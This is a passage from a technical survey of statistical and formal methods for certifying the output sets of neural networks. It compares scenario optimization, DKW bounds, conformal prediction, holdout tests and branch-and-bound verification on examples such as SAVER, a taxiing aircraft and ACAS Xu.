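Part of the excess comes from using d where d − 1 is enough. With d − 1 = 0, the formula gives 10,928 samples for ε = 0.001. The rest comes from the factor e/(e − 1), which is useful for problems with several variables but is unnecessary here. Another explicit formula in *Randomized Methods* reduces to (1/ε) ln(1/β) for a single variable and gives 6,908, three more than the minimum.

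The additional samples increase confidence but also make the ball larger. With 12,510 samples, the chance of a bad draw is at most 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, far below the 0.001 that the user asked for.

### What a fixed centre costs

The number of samples no longer depends on the number of outputs, but a badly placed centre makes the ball larger than necessary. The toy network with the L-shaped outputs maps the midpoint of the input segment, (0, 0), to the corner of the L, which is also at (0, 0). An engineer who treats this corner as the noise-free output and centres the disk there needs a radius of 0.95 to contain 95 percent of the outputs. With the best centre, a radius of 0.672 is enough, and the disk has half the area.

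The engineer can find a better centre from a separate pilot batch, for instance by using the centre of the smallest ball that encloses it. Taking the centre from the main batch would invalidate the proof, because the distances would all depend on that centre and would no longer be independent. The rule for d = n + 1 would then apply to the smallest enclosing ball instead.

### Bounding the whole distribution

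SAVER also offers a method that doesn't depend on the single largest distance. It estimates the distribution function F(t) = P(D ≤ t) by the empirical distribution function F̂(t), the fraction of the samples with a signed distance of at most t. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality bounds the largest gap between the two curves:

P( |F̂(t) − F(t)| > γ for some t ) ≤ 2e^(−2Nγ²)

Here γ is the error that the user is willing to accept. (SAVER writes ε for it.) Setting the right-hand side to β gives the sample size

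N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2γ²)

*A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) traces the inequality to a bound that Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1956. Birnbaum and McCarty conjectured the best constant two years later, and Massart proved the conjecture in 1990 under a mild restriction on the failure probability. Reeve's proof removes that restriction.

SAVER searches for the θ at which F̂(θ) = 1 − ε. In effect, it sorts the distances and takes the one that leaves a share ε of the samples outside. A few extreme outputs then have little influence on the radius. However, the guarantee is weaker than the stated one. The inequality allows the true coverage to be lower than the empirical coverage by γ, so it only gives

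F(θ) ≥ F̂(θ) − γ = 1 − ε − γ

In all three of SAVER's examples γ equals ε, so the guaranteed coverage is 0.998 instead of the target 0.999, 0.98 instead of 0.99, and 0.8 instead of 0.9. The true coverage is usually much closer to the target, but it is about as likely to be slightly below the target as above it, even though the user asked for 99.9 percent confidence that it is not below.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* how to use the inequality without this loss. They use it to draw a confidence band of width 2γ around the empirical curve, then read quantiles from the band's edges instead of the curve. For example, 100 simulated runs of coupon collecting gave an estimate of 10 for the 0.3 quantile, with a confidence interval of 9 to 11.

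For SAVER's problem, the upper edge of that interval is the smallest θ with F̂(θ) − γ ≥ 1 − ε. When γ = ε, this requires F̂(θ) = 1, so θ must be the largest sampled distance. The DKW method then gives the same radius as the scenario method would for those samples, but it requires far more samples (3,800,452 for ε = γ = 0.001, compared with 6,905 under the exact rule). A radius below this maximum requires γ < ε, and the required N grows as 1/γ².

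Only overestimates of the coverage can invalidate the set, so the engineer could also use the one-sided version of the inequality, which Reeve proves with the bound e^(−2Nγ²). This lowers the required number of samples from 3,800,452 to 3,453,878. A much larger reduction is possible because the DKW error has to cover every point of the curve, including the middle, where the empirical fraction fluctuates most. Reeve's main theorem can also be applied to a single point, and with SAVER's 3.8 million samples it raises the guaranteed coverage of the 99.9 percent radius from 0.998 to about 0.9989.

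The uniform band holds for all coverage levels at once, so an engineer can read off the radii for 90, 95 and 99 percent coverage from one set of samples, or choose the level after seeing the data. Budde and colleagues point out that the confidence doesn't have to be split among the levels. Unlike the largest distance, the band can also show that a set fails. If F̂(0) + γ < 1 − ε, then too few outputs fall in C, with confidence 1 − β.

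### Inputs without a mean

The inputs in SAVER's first example follow a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance. A standard Cauchy variable exceeds 1,000 in absolute value about once in 1,570 draws. Sampling can handle this because the guarantees depend only on how the distances rank, not on their average. The earlier analytical method in *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions* (Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shares this advantage. It follows the input distribution through a network's layers using Fourier transforms, which exist even when the mean does not.

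The SAVER network has four inputs, two layers of ten neurons and two outputs. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues started with a disk of radius 20,000 around the origin, which they expected to be too large, and set ε = 0.001 and β = 0.001. Both methods accepted the disk. The scenario method then reduced the radius by 3,779.28, to about 16,221, which is 21 times the DKW method's final radius of about 767, a reduction of 19,232.62.

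The heavy tail accounts for a gap of this size. The probability that a Cauchy variable exceeds a large value t in absolute value is approximately 2/(πt). A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so along any fixed direction its output eventually grows in proportion to its input. The tail of the output distance therefore has the same form,

P( ‖Y‖ > t ) ≈ k/t

where k depends on the weights. The radius that leaves out a share ε of the outputs is k/ε. The largest of N distances is below m with probability

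(1 − k/m)^N ≈ e^(−Nk/m)

and setting this to one half gives a median of m = Nk/ln 2. Dividing by k/ε, we get

typical ratio ≈ Nε / ln 2 = 12.51 / 0.693 ≈ 18

Because the weights cancel out, this ratio is typical of any ReLU network with Cauchy inputs whose output grows with those inputs. The ratio varies widely, lying between about 5 and 119 in 80 percent of draws, and the observed value of 21 is close to the median. For comparison, if the distance were the absolute value of a Gaussian variable, the largest of 12,510 samples would typically exceed the 99.9 percent point by only about 22 percent.

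The DKW radius implies that k is about 0.77, which makes it possible to estimate what other choices would have given:

| Method | Samples | Radius | Coverage guaranteed with 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAVER, scenario | 12,510 | 16,221 | 0.999 |
| SAVER, DKW | 3,800,452 | 767 | 0.998 |
| Largest distance, exact sample size | 6,905 | typically 7,600 | 0.999 |
| Edge of the DKW band, γ = 0.001 | 3,800,452 | typically 4.2 million | 0.999 |
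| Edge of the DKW band, γ = 0.0005 | 15,201,805 | about 1,530 | 0.999 |

The small DKW radius thus comes with a weaker guarantee. Using the edge of the DKW band with the same samples would have produced a disk hundreds of times wider than the scenario disk. A 99.9 percent guarantee with a radius near 1,530 is possible, but it takes about 1,200 times as many samples as SAVER's scenario method. Using a lower-ranked distance with a bound made for that purpose also avoids the extreme samples, and it takes fewer samples than DKW.

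By the same estimate of k, about 146 of the 3.8 million DKW samples should have fallen outside the disk of radius 20,000 from the initial test. Subtracting the error of 0.001 from the empirical coverage leaves about 0.99896, just short of the required 0.999. The disk almost certainly does contain more than 99.9 percent of the outputs, since its estimated coverage is 99.996 percent, but the DKW inequality with this γ doesn't prove it. The scenario test did prove it, but with some luck, since a fresh draw of 12,510 samples would contain an output outside the disk about 38 percent of the time.

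### The taxiing aircraft

For the aircraft, SAVER treats the whole simulation as the function f. The Cessna starts 5 metres from the centreline with a heading angle of 10 degrees and taxis 100 metres along the runway at 5 metres per second. The controller sets the steering angle to −0.74 times TaxiNet's position estimate minus 0.44 times its heading estimate. The output is the aircraft's actual final cross-track position. This must be within 1 metre of the centreline with probability at least 0.9, so C is a one-dimensional ball with centre 0 and radius 1.

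With γ = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the DKW method required 381 simulations, which took two hours, and the scenario method required 126. The aircraft failed the test under both methods. The DKW method enlarged the interval by 0.9 metres and the scenario method by 1.25 metres.

The resulting intervals extend 1.9 and 2.25 metres to either side of the centreline. The wider one contains the final position with probability at least 90 percent, at 99.9 percent confidence, and the exact rule raises that bound to 94.7 percent for its 126 samples. For the narrower interval, the DKW inequality guarantees only 80 percent coverage. Its true coverage is probably within about 3 percentage points of 90 percent, because the empirical fraction varies by roughly that much with 381 runs.

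Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the aircraft cannot stay within 1 metre with 90 percent probability. That is plausible, because the positive DKW enlargement means that fewer than 90 percent of the runs ended within the limit. But the DKW band would prove it only if fewer than 80 percent of the runs had ended within the limit, and they don't report the fraction.

### The handwritten 7

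The remaining example tests an image classifier on a picture of the digit 7 from MNIST. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.25 to each pixel and required the network to recognize the digit with probability at least 0.99. The classifier gives each of the ten digits a score, and C should be the polytope in which the score for 7 is at least as high as any of the other nine. They drew 38,005 samples for the DKW method and 1,251 for the scenario method, and report that the classifier did not meet the requirement.

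The published formulas make this verdict uncertain. They define C by Ay ≤ b, where b is zero and each row of A subtracts one rival's score from the score for 7. As written, C contains the outputs where 7 has the lowest score, so a perfect classifier would always fail the test. The formula for the signed distance inside C, however, gives the right sign only if the inequality is Ay ≥ b. This is most likely a misprint, since the accompanying text describes the correct requirement. But if the toolbox's code contains the same reversal, the failure is not evidence about the classifier, so the code is worth checking before relying on the verdict.

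## 2023–2026: setting the radius with discarded samples, holdout tests and conformal prediction

If the radius must equal the largest sampled distance, one outlier can determine it, as in SAVER's test with Cauchy inputs. The chance constraint allows the ball to exclude some outputs, and several methods use this allowance. Some can also certify sets that are not norm balls.

### Discarding the most distant outputs

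In 2011, Campi and Garatti published a theorem that lets an engineer remove samples from a scenario program and still keep a guarantee. The engineer draws N samples, removes k of them by a rule chosen in advance and solves the program for the rest. If the centre is fixed, the natural rule is to remove the k largest distances, so that the radius is the next largest. The guarantee becomes

P( V > ε ) ≤ Σ from i = 0 to k of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i)

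To see why, let q be the radius that leaves out exactly a share ε of the outputs. The chosen radius is smaller than q only if at most k samples lie beyond q, and the sum is the probability that this happens. With k = 0, the sum reduces to (1 − ε)^N, the rule for the largest distance.

For ε = β = 0.001, SAVER uses 12,510 samples, which is more than it needs to set the radius to the largest distance. It could discard two samples, because the sum for k = 2 is 0.00034, still below the 0.001 that the user asked for. Under the tail estimated earlier for the Cauchy example, the largest of 12,510 distances is typically about 13,800 and the third largest about 3,600, so discarding two samples reduces the typical radius by almost three quarters without running the network again.

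With more samples, the engineer can discard more and get closer to the ideal radius, which is about 767 in this example:

| Distances discarded | Samples needed for ε = β = 0.001 | Typical radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,905 | 7,600 |
| 2 | about 11,200 | 3,200 |
| 10 | about 24,100 | 1,700 |
| 100 | about 135,000 | 1,000 |

With the 3.8 million samples that SAVER's DKW method used, an engineer could discard about 3,600 distances and get a radius near 810 with a guaranteed coverage of 0.999.

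The engineer has to choose k before looking at the distances. An engineer who sorts the distances first and discards everything above an obvious gap can't use this bound.

Discarding costs more if the program also chooses the centre. For d decision variables, O'Sullivan and colleagues give the 2011 bound as

P( V > ε ) ≤ C(k + d − 1, k) Σ from i = 0 to k + d − 1 of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i)

For a disk and ten discarded samples, the factor in front is 66. A 2023 theorem by Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos avoids this factor for fully supported problems if the engineer repeatedly solves the problem and removes all d support samples. Choosing the best samples to remove is also hard, because, as Braun and colleagues point out, finding the smallest-volume norm ball around a prescribed number of the points is NP-hard.

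### Testing the set on fresh samples

A holdout test avoids these complications by using separate samples for the fit and the guarantee. The engineer fits a set to one batch of outputs by any method, then draws M fresh outputs and counts how many fall outside the set. Because the set is fixed before the fresh outputs are drawn, each one falls outside independently with the same unknown probability V, so the count follows a binomial distribution.

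If there are k misses, the upper bound on V is the largest e for which

Σ from i = 0 to k of C(M, i) eⁱ (1 − e)^(M − i) ≥ β

If the violation probability were any larger, the chance of seeing so few misses would be less than β. The formula doesn't involve the dimension or the set's shape.

With no misses, the condition is (1 − e)^M ≥ β. For β = 10⁻⁹, 405 fresh samples without a miss certify 95 percent coverage, regardless of the number of network outputs. The exoskeleton's general ellipsoid needed 1,510 samples for the same guarantee, but a holdout test also needs a separate batch for fitting. If one of the 405 samples misses, the bound on V rises from 5.0 to 5.7 percent, and if five miss, it rises to 8.0 percent.

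A good set is more likely to pass if the test allows some misses. The exoskeleton ellipsoid for the middle of the movement misses 0.73 percent of outputs, so it has only a 5 percent chance of containing all 405 fresh samples. With about 660 samples, the engineer can allow five misses and still certify 95 percent coverage, and the ellipsoid would pass about 65 percent of the time.

Devonport and Arcak checked their ellipsoids with 46,052 fresh samples, which amounts to a much larger holdout test. At β = 10⁻⁹, this test alone is enough to prove that this ellipsoid misses at most about 1 percent.

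If an engineer is unhappy with the result and enlarges the set to include the outputs that fell outside it, the enlarged set must be tested on new samples.

No number of fresh samples can bring the bound on V down to zero. Dietrich and colleagues ask whether an engineer could instead enlarge the set until it contains every possible output, using a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast a function can change. They consider inputs spread uniformly over a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions and construct a function that is positive, meaning unsafe, with probability ε but reaches Lε^(1/n). For 784 inputs and ε = 0.001, this is 0.991L, compared with L for ε = 1. So in high dimensions, a low probability of violation hardly limits how severe violations can be. Limiting them to a chosen size γ takes on the order of (L/γ)ⁿ samples.

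### The conformal radius

Split conformal prediction is a standard way to attach a region of likely values to a prediction. The user sets aside a calibration sample, gives each point in it a score for how unusual it is, and derives a threshold from the sorted scores. For a ball, the score can be the distance from a centre chosen without the calibration data. With M calibration distances, the radius is

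r = the ⌈(M + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest distance

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 distances and ε = 0.05, it is the 95th smallest, so the four largest lie outside.

The guarantee follows from exchangeability. A new distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible positions among the 99 old ones, and it exceeds the 95th smallest in five of them. The chance of a miss is therefore 5 percent, averaged over calibration samples.

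For any one calibration set, the violation probability can exceed 5 percent. If the distances have a continuous distribution, this happens exactly when at most four of the 99 samples fall among the most distant 5 percent of outputs, which occurs in 44 percent of draws. An engineer who calibrates once and then uses the ball for a million camera frames relies on a single draw, and so needs coverage at a stated confidence.

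With 1,000 calibration distances and ε = 0.05, the conformal radius is the 951st smallest distance, which leaves 49 outside. For confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵, the discarding bound allows only 22 outside, so the radius is the 978th smallest. O'Sullivan and colleagues also quote a simpler correction, which raises the target coverage by √(ln(1/β)/(2M)). In this example, it raises the target by 7.6 percentage points to 102.6 percent, so it gives no finite radius. The simpler correction needs more than 2,300 samples to give one, whereas the discarding bound needs only 225.

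### Learning the shape before calibrating the size

The score can be a norm fitted to the data instead of an ordinary distance. An engineer can fit an ellipsoid to a training batch, score each calibration output y by the fitted norm ‖A(y − c)‖ and scale the ellipsoid by the threshold. The training batch determines the ellipsoid's centre, proportions and tilt, and the calibration batch sets only its scale. A poorly fitted shape makes the final set larger but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

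*Adaptive inference with random ellipsoids through Conformal Conditional Linear Expectation* (Henderson, Mazoyer and Gamboa, 2024) builds such ellipsoids from the covariances of the prediction errors and the inputs. It shows that the ellipsoids have a smaller volume than ordinary conformal balls when the distribution is elliptical.

Braun and colleagues minimize the volume directly. They use Devonport and Arcak's objective, −log det A, but require the set to contain at least a chosen fraction of the training points instead of all of them. Because this problem is NP-hard, they offer two approximations. One is a convex problem that a standard solver can handle, but outlying points influence it more. The other writes the objective as the difference of two convex functions and improves the solution iteratively, though it may stop at a set that isn't the smallest. On Gaussian data, the two gave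 almost the same ellipse. On skewed exponential data, the convex version stretched towards the tail, while the iterative one stayed around the densest points.

They also choose the norm's exponent p from the data. In one test, this gave p = 1.98 for Gaussian data, close to the ellipse's p = 2, and p = 0.94 for exponential data. For p below 1, the formula no longer defines a norm, and the set curves inwards between its tips. Calibration still works because it uses only the ranking of the scores.

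A score can also describe a whole data set. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, add Gaussian noise to the test inputs and look for the smallest θ for which

P( mean squared error ≤ θ ) ≥ 1 − α

They estimate θ by simulation, treating the network as a black box. This is the same problem as that of a ball with a fixed centre, with the error in place of the distance, so the discarding bound could give a confidence level for their estimate.

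With α = 0.05, they raised the noise from zero to one standard deviation of each input feature. On 1,000 MNIST images, θ reached twice the noise-free error at 0.15 standard deviations when every pixel was noisy, and at 0.46 when a quarter of them were. For a heart-disease classifier, θ stayed below twice the noise-free error over the whole range. Because the error is an average over the data set, θ can be low even when the errors on some inputs are large.

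Levene and Harris also rank the five networks with a robustness index, but the ranking is misleading if the size of the error matters. The index rescales every curve to run from 0 to 1, so it measures how late a curve rises but not how far it rises. A network that predicts cancer death rates ranks first, although its θ doubles at noise of 0.05 standard deviations and reaches about 18 times the noise-free error at 0.41.

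### One theorem under two names

The conformal radius and the radius after discarding are both order statistics, meaning values picked by their rank in a sorted sample. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, proved the general connection. They treat the conformal threshold as the solution of a scenario program with one variable:

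minimize r subject to scoreᵢ ≤ r for all but k of the samples

Setting k = ⌊(M + 1)ε⌋ − 1, where the brackets mean rounding down, gives exactly the conformal threshold. The violation probability then follows a beta distribution by conformal theory, and the binomial sum in the discarding bound is another way of writing that distribution.

O'Sullivan and colleagues proved the connection in both directions. Starting from a fully supported scenario program, they score each sample by how nearly it violates the solution. For an enclosing ball, the score is the distance from the fitted centre minus the fitted radius. The support samples lie on the boundary, so they have the highest scores. If the conformal tolerance is d/(N + 1), the conformal set equals the set that the scenario program fits to N samples. They use this result to recover the bound d/(N + 1) on the average violation from conformal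 theory.

They also object that Lin and Bansal count the failures after sampling and use that count in the bound as the number of discarded samples. The discarding theorem requires this number to be fixed in advance.

Their application was collision avoidance for three simulated cars. A neural network had learned which starting states are safe, and they simulated the cars from states it classified as safe. In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed, which gives a safe fraction of at least 99.979 percent with 90 percent confidence. At β = 10⁻¹⁶, accepting some failures raised the certified share of the state space from 0.56 to 0.81 and lowered the guaranteed safe fraction from 99.999 to 99.974 percent.

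The objection applies to the proof but does not invalidate the numbers for any one set. If the set of states is fixed before the simulations are run, counting failures is a holdout test, and the binomial bound is valid for any number of failures. Choosing among many candidate sets using the same simulations adds risk, but at β = 10⁻¹⁶ even a thousand candidates would raise the total risk only to 10⁻¹³.

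In March 2026, Calafiore extended the conformal argument to scenario programs with discarded samples. Suppose the engineer adds a new output to the N old ones and runs the whole procedure again. If the first solution violates the new output, then the second run must either discard that output or use it as a support sample. At most k + d of the N + 1 outputs can be in either group, so by exchangeability

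E[V] ≤ (k + d) / (N + 1)

The argument requires that deleting any other sample leaves the solution unchanged, and an arbitrary discarding rule may not satisfy this. For a disk with ten discarded samples, the bound on the average is 13/(N + 1), while the general bound of 2011 leads to one 66 times as large. But Calafiore's result concerns only the average and doesn't provide a sharper bound at a stated confidence.

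Calafiore also gives a rule for dividing the risk among several outputs or time steps. It works like Anderson and Sojoudi's method for several safety conditions, but allows unequal shares. In one simulation, a controller predicted four steps ahead using 120 calibration runs, with a total tolerance of 22 percent and six discarded distances. The resulting region missed about 6 percent of trajectories however the risk was divided, but the division affected the controller's behaviour. With most of the risk assigned to the later steps, the controller applied an average input of 0.35 and exceeded the output limit in 1.7 percent of cases. With most of it assigned to the early steps, the average input was 0.24 and the controller exceeded the limit in 0.25 percent of cases.

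### Bounds computed after solving

Since a problem often has far fewer support samples than decision variables, the engineer can gain by counting them after solving and computing the tolerance from the count. Dietrich, Devonport and Arcak (2024), in *Nonconvex Scenario Optimization for Data-Driven Reachability*, use a formula of this kind that Campi, Garatti and Ramponi published in 2018. With s support samples among N,

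ε(s) = 1 − ( β / ( N · C(N, s) ) )^(1/(N − s))

The formula comes from adding up the probabilities of the possible bad draws. There are C(N, s) groups of s samples that could determine the solution. If a group's solution has a violation probability above ε, the other N − s samples all satisfy it with probability below (1 − ε)^(N − s). The formula follows from giving each possible value of s an equal share β/N of the risk and solving C(N, s)(1 − ε)^(N − s) = β/N for ε.

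This derivation doesn't use convexity, so the set can have holes, bends or separate pieces. Dietrich and colleagues tried two kinds of sets on the Duffing oscillator. For the first, they divided the plane into a grid of 400 cells and kept every cell that contained a sample. The first sample to land in a cell counts as a support sample, so s is the number of cells kept. With 1,000 samples and β = 10⁻⁹, they kept 67 cells. Because this problem is convex in its 400 variables, d can replace the first N in the formula, which gave a tolerance of 25.1 percent. The calculation took 1.7 seconds.

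For the second, they added two bell-shaped functions, called radial basis functions, and took the region where the sum exceeds a threshold. This kind of region can bend to follow the samples. They report 19 support samples and a tolerance of 11.82 percent, although the formula gives 11.46 percent for 19 samples and 11.82 percent for 20. The calculation took about seven minutes because they had to remove each of the 1,000 samples in turn and solve the problem again.

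The true miss rates were far lower. By the counting argument, the grid's average miss rate is at most about 7 percent. Dietrich and colleagues report a much better figure, 99.9966 percent coverage on fresh samples, but their own repetitions make this doubtful. At that coverage, a second run of 1,000 samples would have only 0.034 samples outside the first run's cells on average, so nearly every run would find the same cells. In 100 repetitions, however, the number of cells varied between 63 and 72.

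Collecting more samples doesn't always improve such a bound, because the number of support samples can grow too. With radial basis functions, the tolerance fell from 11.8 to 3.3 percent when the number of samples increased from 1,000 to 2,000, but rose to 3.5 percent at 3,000.

In 2025, Dietrich and colleagues compared this approach with the holdout test on the same kind of set. They gave each method 3,000 samples and β = 10⁻⁹, and tried nine ways of dividing the holdout samples between fitting and testing. The upper bounds on the violation probability included:

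| Samples for fitting / testing | Duffing oscillator | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 2,990 | 0.776 | 0.765 |
| 100 / 2,900 | 0.089 | 0.120 |
| 1,000 / 2,000 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| 1,500 / 1,500 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| 2,000 / 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| 2,990 / 10 | 0.874 | 0.874 |
| Support samples, all 3,000 for fitting | 0.035 | 0.051 |

A set fitted to ten samples is too small and misses many outputs, and a test on ten samples proves almost nothing even if the set contains all ten. Between these extremes, the holdout test gave bounds about half as large as the support-sample formula. It took 10 to 15 seconds instead of 22 minutes for the Duffing oscillator, and 35 to 50 seconds instead of 5.5 hours for the quadrotor.

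The speed also made it practical to certify whole trajectories. For a simple linear system with two states, Dietrich and colleagues used 1,500 trajectories to fit a region for each time step, then tested the regions on another 1,500. They counted a trajectory as a miss if it left the region at any step. The 138 misses give a bound of 14.4 percent for the whole time span.

A holdout test is less attractive when each sample is expensive, for instance when it comes from a physical experiment, because the test samples don't help to fit the set. For such cases, Garatti and Campi's nonconvex theory of 2025 gives a sharper bound from the number of support samples. The tolerance is ε = 1 − t, where t is the solution between 0 and 1 of

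C(N, s) t^(N − s) = (β/N) Σ from m = s to N − 1 of C(m, s) t^(m − s)

This equation gives a tolerance of 3.3 percent for 1,510 samples, β = 10⁻⁹ and 11 support samples, which is roughly the number of support samples inferred for one of the exoskeleton ellipsoids. Even the version of the 2018 formula for convex problems gives 5.6 percent, which is worse than the 5 percent guaranteed before sampling.

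Pantazis and Chong (November 2026), in *Set-based State Estimation for Unknown Dynamical Systems from Noisy Output Data*, apply the theory to a system whose internal state nobody can measure directly. They fit boxes around the sensor readings at each time step and work backwards to the states that could have produced those readings. The sensors must be able to distinguish every pair of states, or the estimated set can be infinitely large.

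Their program lets any training trajectory leave the boxes but penalizes each one that does, so the optimization determines which trajectories to discard and how many. The count s includes the discarded trajectories and those needed to reproduce the solution, so the guarantee accounts for discards chosen after seeing the data. The same trajectories serve for fitting and certification. The certificate covers both the size of the estimated sets and whether they contain the true state.

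In simulations of a nonlinear system with two states, Pantazis and Chong increased the number of trajectories from 500 to 2,000 and tested each result on 2,500 new ones. The measured violation rate and its guaranteed bound both fell, and the gap between them narrowed. The penalty controls the balance between coverage and size, much as λ does in Anderson and Sojoudi's program.

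## 2019–2026: guarantees that use the network's weights or allow for other input distributions

Other methods can remove the tolerance ε or the risk β from the guarantee, or extend it to input distributions that the engineer did not sample, but they require more information, such as the network's weights, the exact input distribution or a limit on how fast the output can change.

### An ellipsoid from the input's mean and covariance

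Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, compute an output ellipsoid without drawing any samples. They begin with an ellipsoid that contains the input with probability at least 1 − ε. For n inputs with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, it is

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ k

If the input is Gaussian, k comes from the chi-squared distribution. For any other distribution with the same mean and covariance, Chebyshev's inequality gives k = n/ε. With two inputs and ε = 0.05, k is 5.99 in the Gaussian case and 40 in general. Any set that contains the outputs for every input in this ellipsoid also contains a random output with probability at least 1 − ε. The guarantee has no β because it doesn't depend on random samples.

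Checking whether a given set contains all those outputs is NP-hard in general, so Fazlyab and colleagues replace each ReLU operation with simpler conditions. If a neuron receives z and returns v = max(0, z), then v ≥ z, v ≥ 0 and v² = zv. Each pair of neurons also satisfies (vⱼ − vᵢ)² ≤ (vⱼ − vᵢ)(zⱼ − zᵢ). A solver then looks for an output ellipsoid ‖Ay − b‖₂ ≤ 1, a number t ≥ 0 and weights for the conditions such that

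1 − ‖Ay − b‖² ≥ t (k − (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)) + weighted sum of the ReLU conditions

for all values of x and v. For an input in the first ellipsoid, the right-hand side is nonnegative, so the output must lie in the second. Both sides are quadratic, which turns the requirement into a condition on the eigenvalues of a matrix. The result is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex problem, and the objective is the same −log det A that Devonport and Arcak minimize.

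The computation required grows quickly with the number of neurons. The conditions on pairs alone add 1,225 weights for a hidden layer of 50 neurons and 523,776 for one of 1,024. Fazlyab and colleagues tested networks with two inputs, two outputs and at most 50 hidden neurons. In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) ran the method on MNIST networks, and it exhausted 64 gigabytes of memory every time. They also tried it on small random networks, and it certified none of the 49 that met the safety requirement.

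Part of the looseness comes from the input ellipsoid. Suppose a network has 784 independent standard Gaussian inputs and one linear output wᵀx. The output lies within 1.96‖w‖ of zero with probability 95 percent. The input ellipsoid has k ≈ 850, and the output over it reaches √850 ‖w‖, or about 29‖w‖. The certified interval is therefore 15 times as wide as necessary, even though a linear network has no ReLU operations to approximate. Sampling gives a much tighter bound here, typically about 2.96‖w‖, which is the largest of 225 sampled distances, enough for ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁵.

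### Enclosing the probability between two limits

Branch and bound divides the inputs into regions and proves which of them are safe. Boetius and colleagues first posted an algorithm of this kind, called PV, in 2024. It starts with one box that contains all inputs and repeats these steps:

1. Take the undecided boxes with the highest probability.
2. Use the network's weights to compute a lower and an upper bound on the safety level over each box.
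3. If the lower bound is nonnegative, the whole box is safe, so add its probability to the proven minimum. If the upper bound is negative, the whole box is unsafe, so subtract its probability from the proven maximum.
4. Split every other box in two.

Suppose a single input is uniform between 0 and 1, and the output is safe when the input is below 0.3. If the bounds are exact, the first split shows that the upper half is unsafe. The second shows that inputs up to 0.25 are safe, and the third that inputs above 0.375 are unsafe. The probability of safety is then between 0.25 and 0.375.

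These limits hold with certainty except for rounding errors, which Boetius and colleagues leave for later work. To compute them, the engineer needs the network's weights and an input distribution for which a computer can calculate the probability that an input falls in a given box. Many common distributions qualify, including Gaussians after a change of coordinates, but a collection of recorded camera images does not. For SAVER's taxiing aircraft, the algorithm would also need bounds for the camera simulation and the aircraft's motion, because the network is only one part of the function.

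PV could also replace the holdout test in certifying a ball fitted to samples. The engineer would set the safety level to r² − ‖y − c‖², which is nonnegative exactly when y is in the ball.

Boetius and colleagues tested PV on ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks for uncrewed aircraft with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. With uniform inputs and no graphics processor, they obtained these bounds on the probability of an unsafe output:

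| Method | Network N4,3 | Network N4,9 | Network N5,8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV after 10 s | 0.17–2.92% | 0.00–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| PV after 1 min | 0.61–2.26% | 0.00–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| PV after 1 h | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| Exact value (time) | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) |
| Upper bound from ε-ProVe (time) | 3.61% (65 s) | 0.73% (20 s) | 4.52% (57 s) |

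The exact values come from another branch-and-bound program. ε-ProVe's upper bounds hold with 99.9 percent confidence. PV found a tighter bound in less time in 13 of 36 cases.

PV compares less well with plain sampling. For the first network, about 1,430 of 100,000 random inputs would give an unsafe output. At β = 10⁻⁹, the binomial formula would then place the true probability between about 1.2 and 1.7 percent, a narrower interval than PV's after an hour. The 100,000 runs take about 1.3 billion multiplications, which a desktop computer can do in roughly a second. On networks like this one, PV's extra computation therefore removes the probability β that the interval is wrong, but does not give a tighter estimate.

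The number of inputs is the main obstacle. Boxes that cross the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs remain undecided, and with n inputs, halving their total probability takes roughly 2ⁿ⁻¹ times as many boxes, or 16 times as many with five inputs. On income-prediction networks with ten neurons, PV finished within 30 minutes for up to seven input variables but exceeded an hour with eight. Networks with up to 10,000 neurons and four input variables took about as long as small ones, possibly because their decision boundaries were no more complicated.

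### Choosing better splits

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use samples to decide where to split a box of inputs. They run the network on random inputs from the box, favour those whose outputs lie near the safety limit, and fit a regression tree that separates safe inputs from unsafe ones. The tree divides the box into smaller boxes, which they call probabilistic hulls. They then use a bound computed from the weights to decide whether each hull is safe, so an unrepresentative sample can slow the method down but can't invalidate the result.

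They compared it with ProbStar, an earlier tool for ReLU networks, using Gaussian inputs. The widths below are the differences between the upper and lower limits on the probability of safety:

| Test | Inputs | Hulls: width and time | ProbStar: width and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ACAS Xu networks | 5 | 0.015–0.076 in 47–386 s | 0.046–0.120 in 145–747 s |
| Rocket-landing controllers, four tests | 9 | 0.079–0.652 in 13–34 s | 0.357–0.832 in 117–225 s |

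The hull method ran on a GPU and ProbStar on a CPU. Li and colleagues also tuned their settings on one of the nine ACAS Xu networks, and the narrowest interval is for that network. They report that branch and bound timed out after two hours on all nine. But their version always split the longest side of a box, whereas PV chooses which side to split more carefully.

Even with better splits, the interval for a network with nine input variables can be 0.65 wide, which is almost useless. With 10,000 randomly sampled inputs, the DKW inequality gives an interval less than 0.04 wide at 99.9 percent confidence, regardless of how many input variables the network has.

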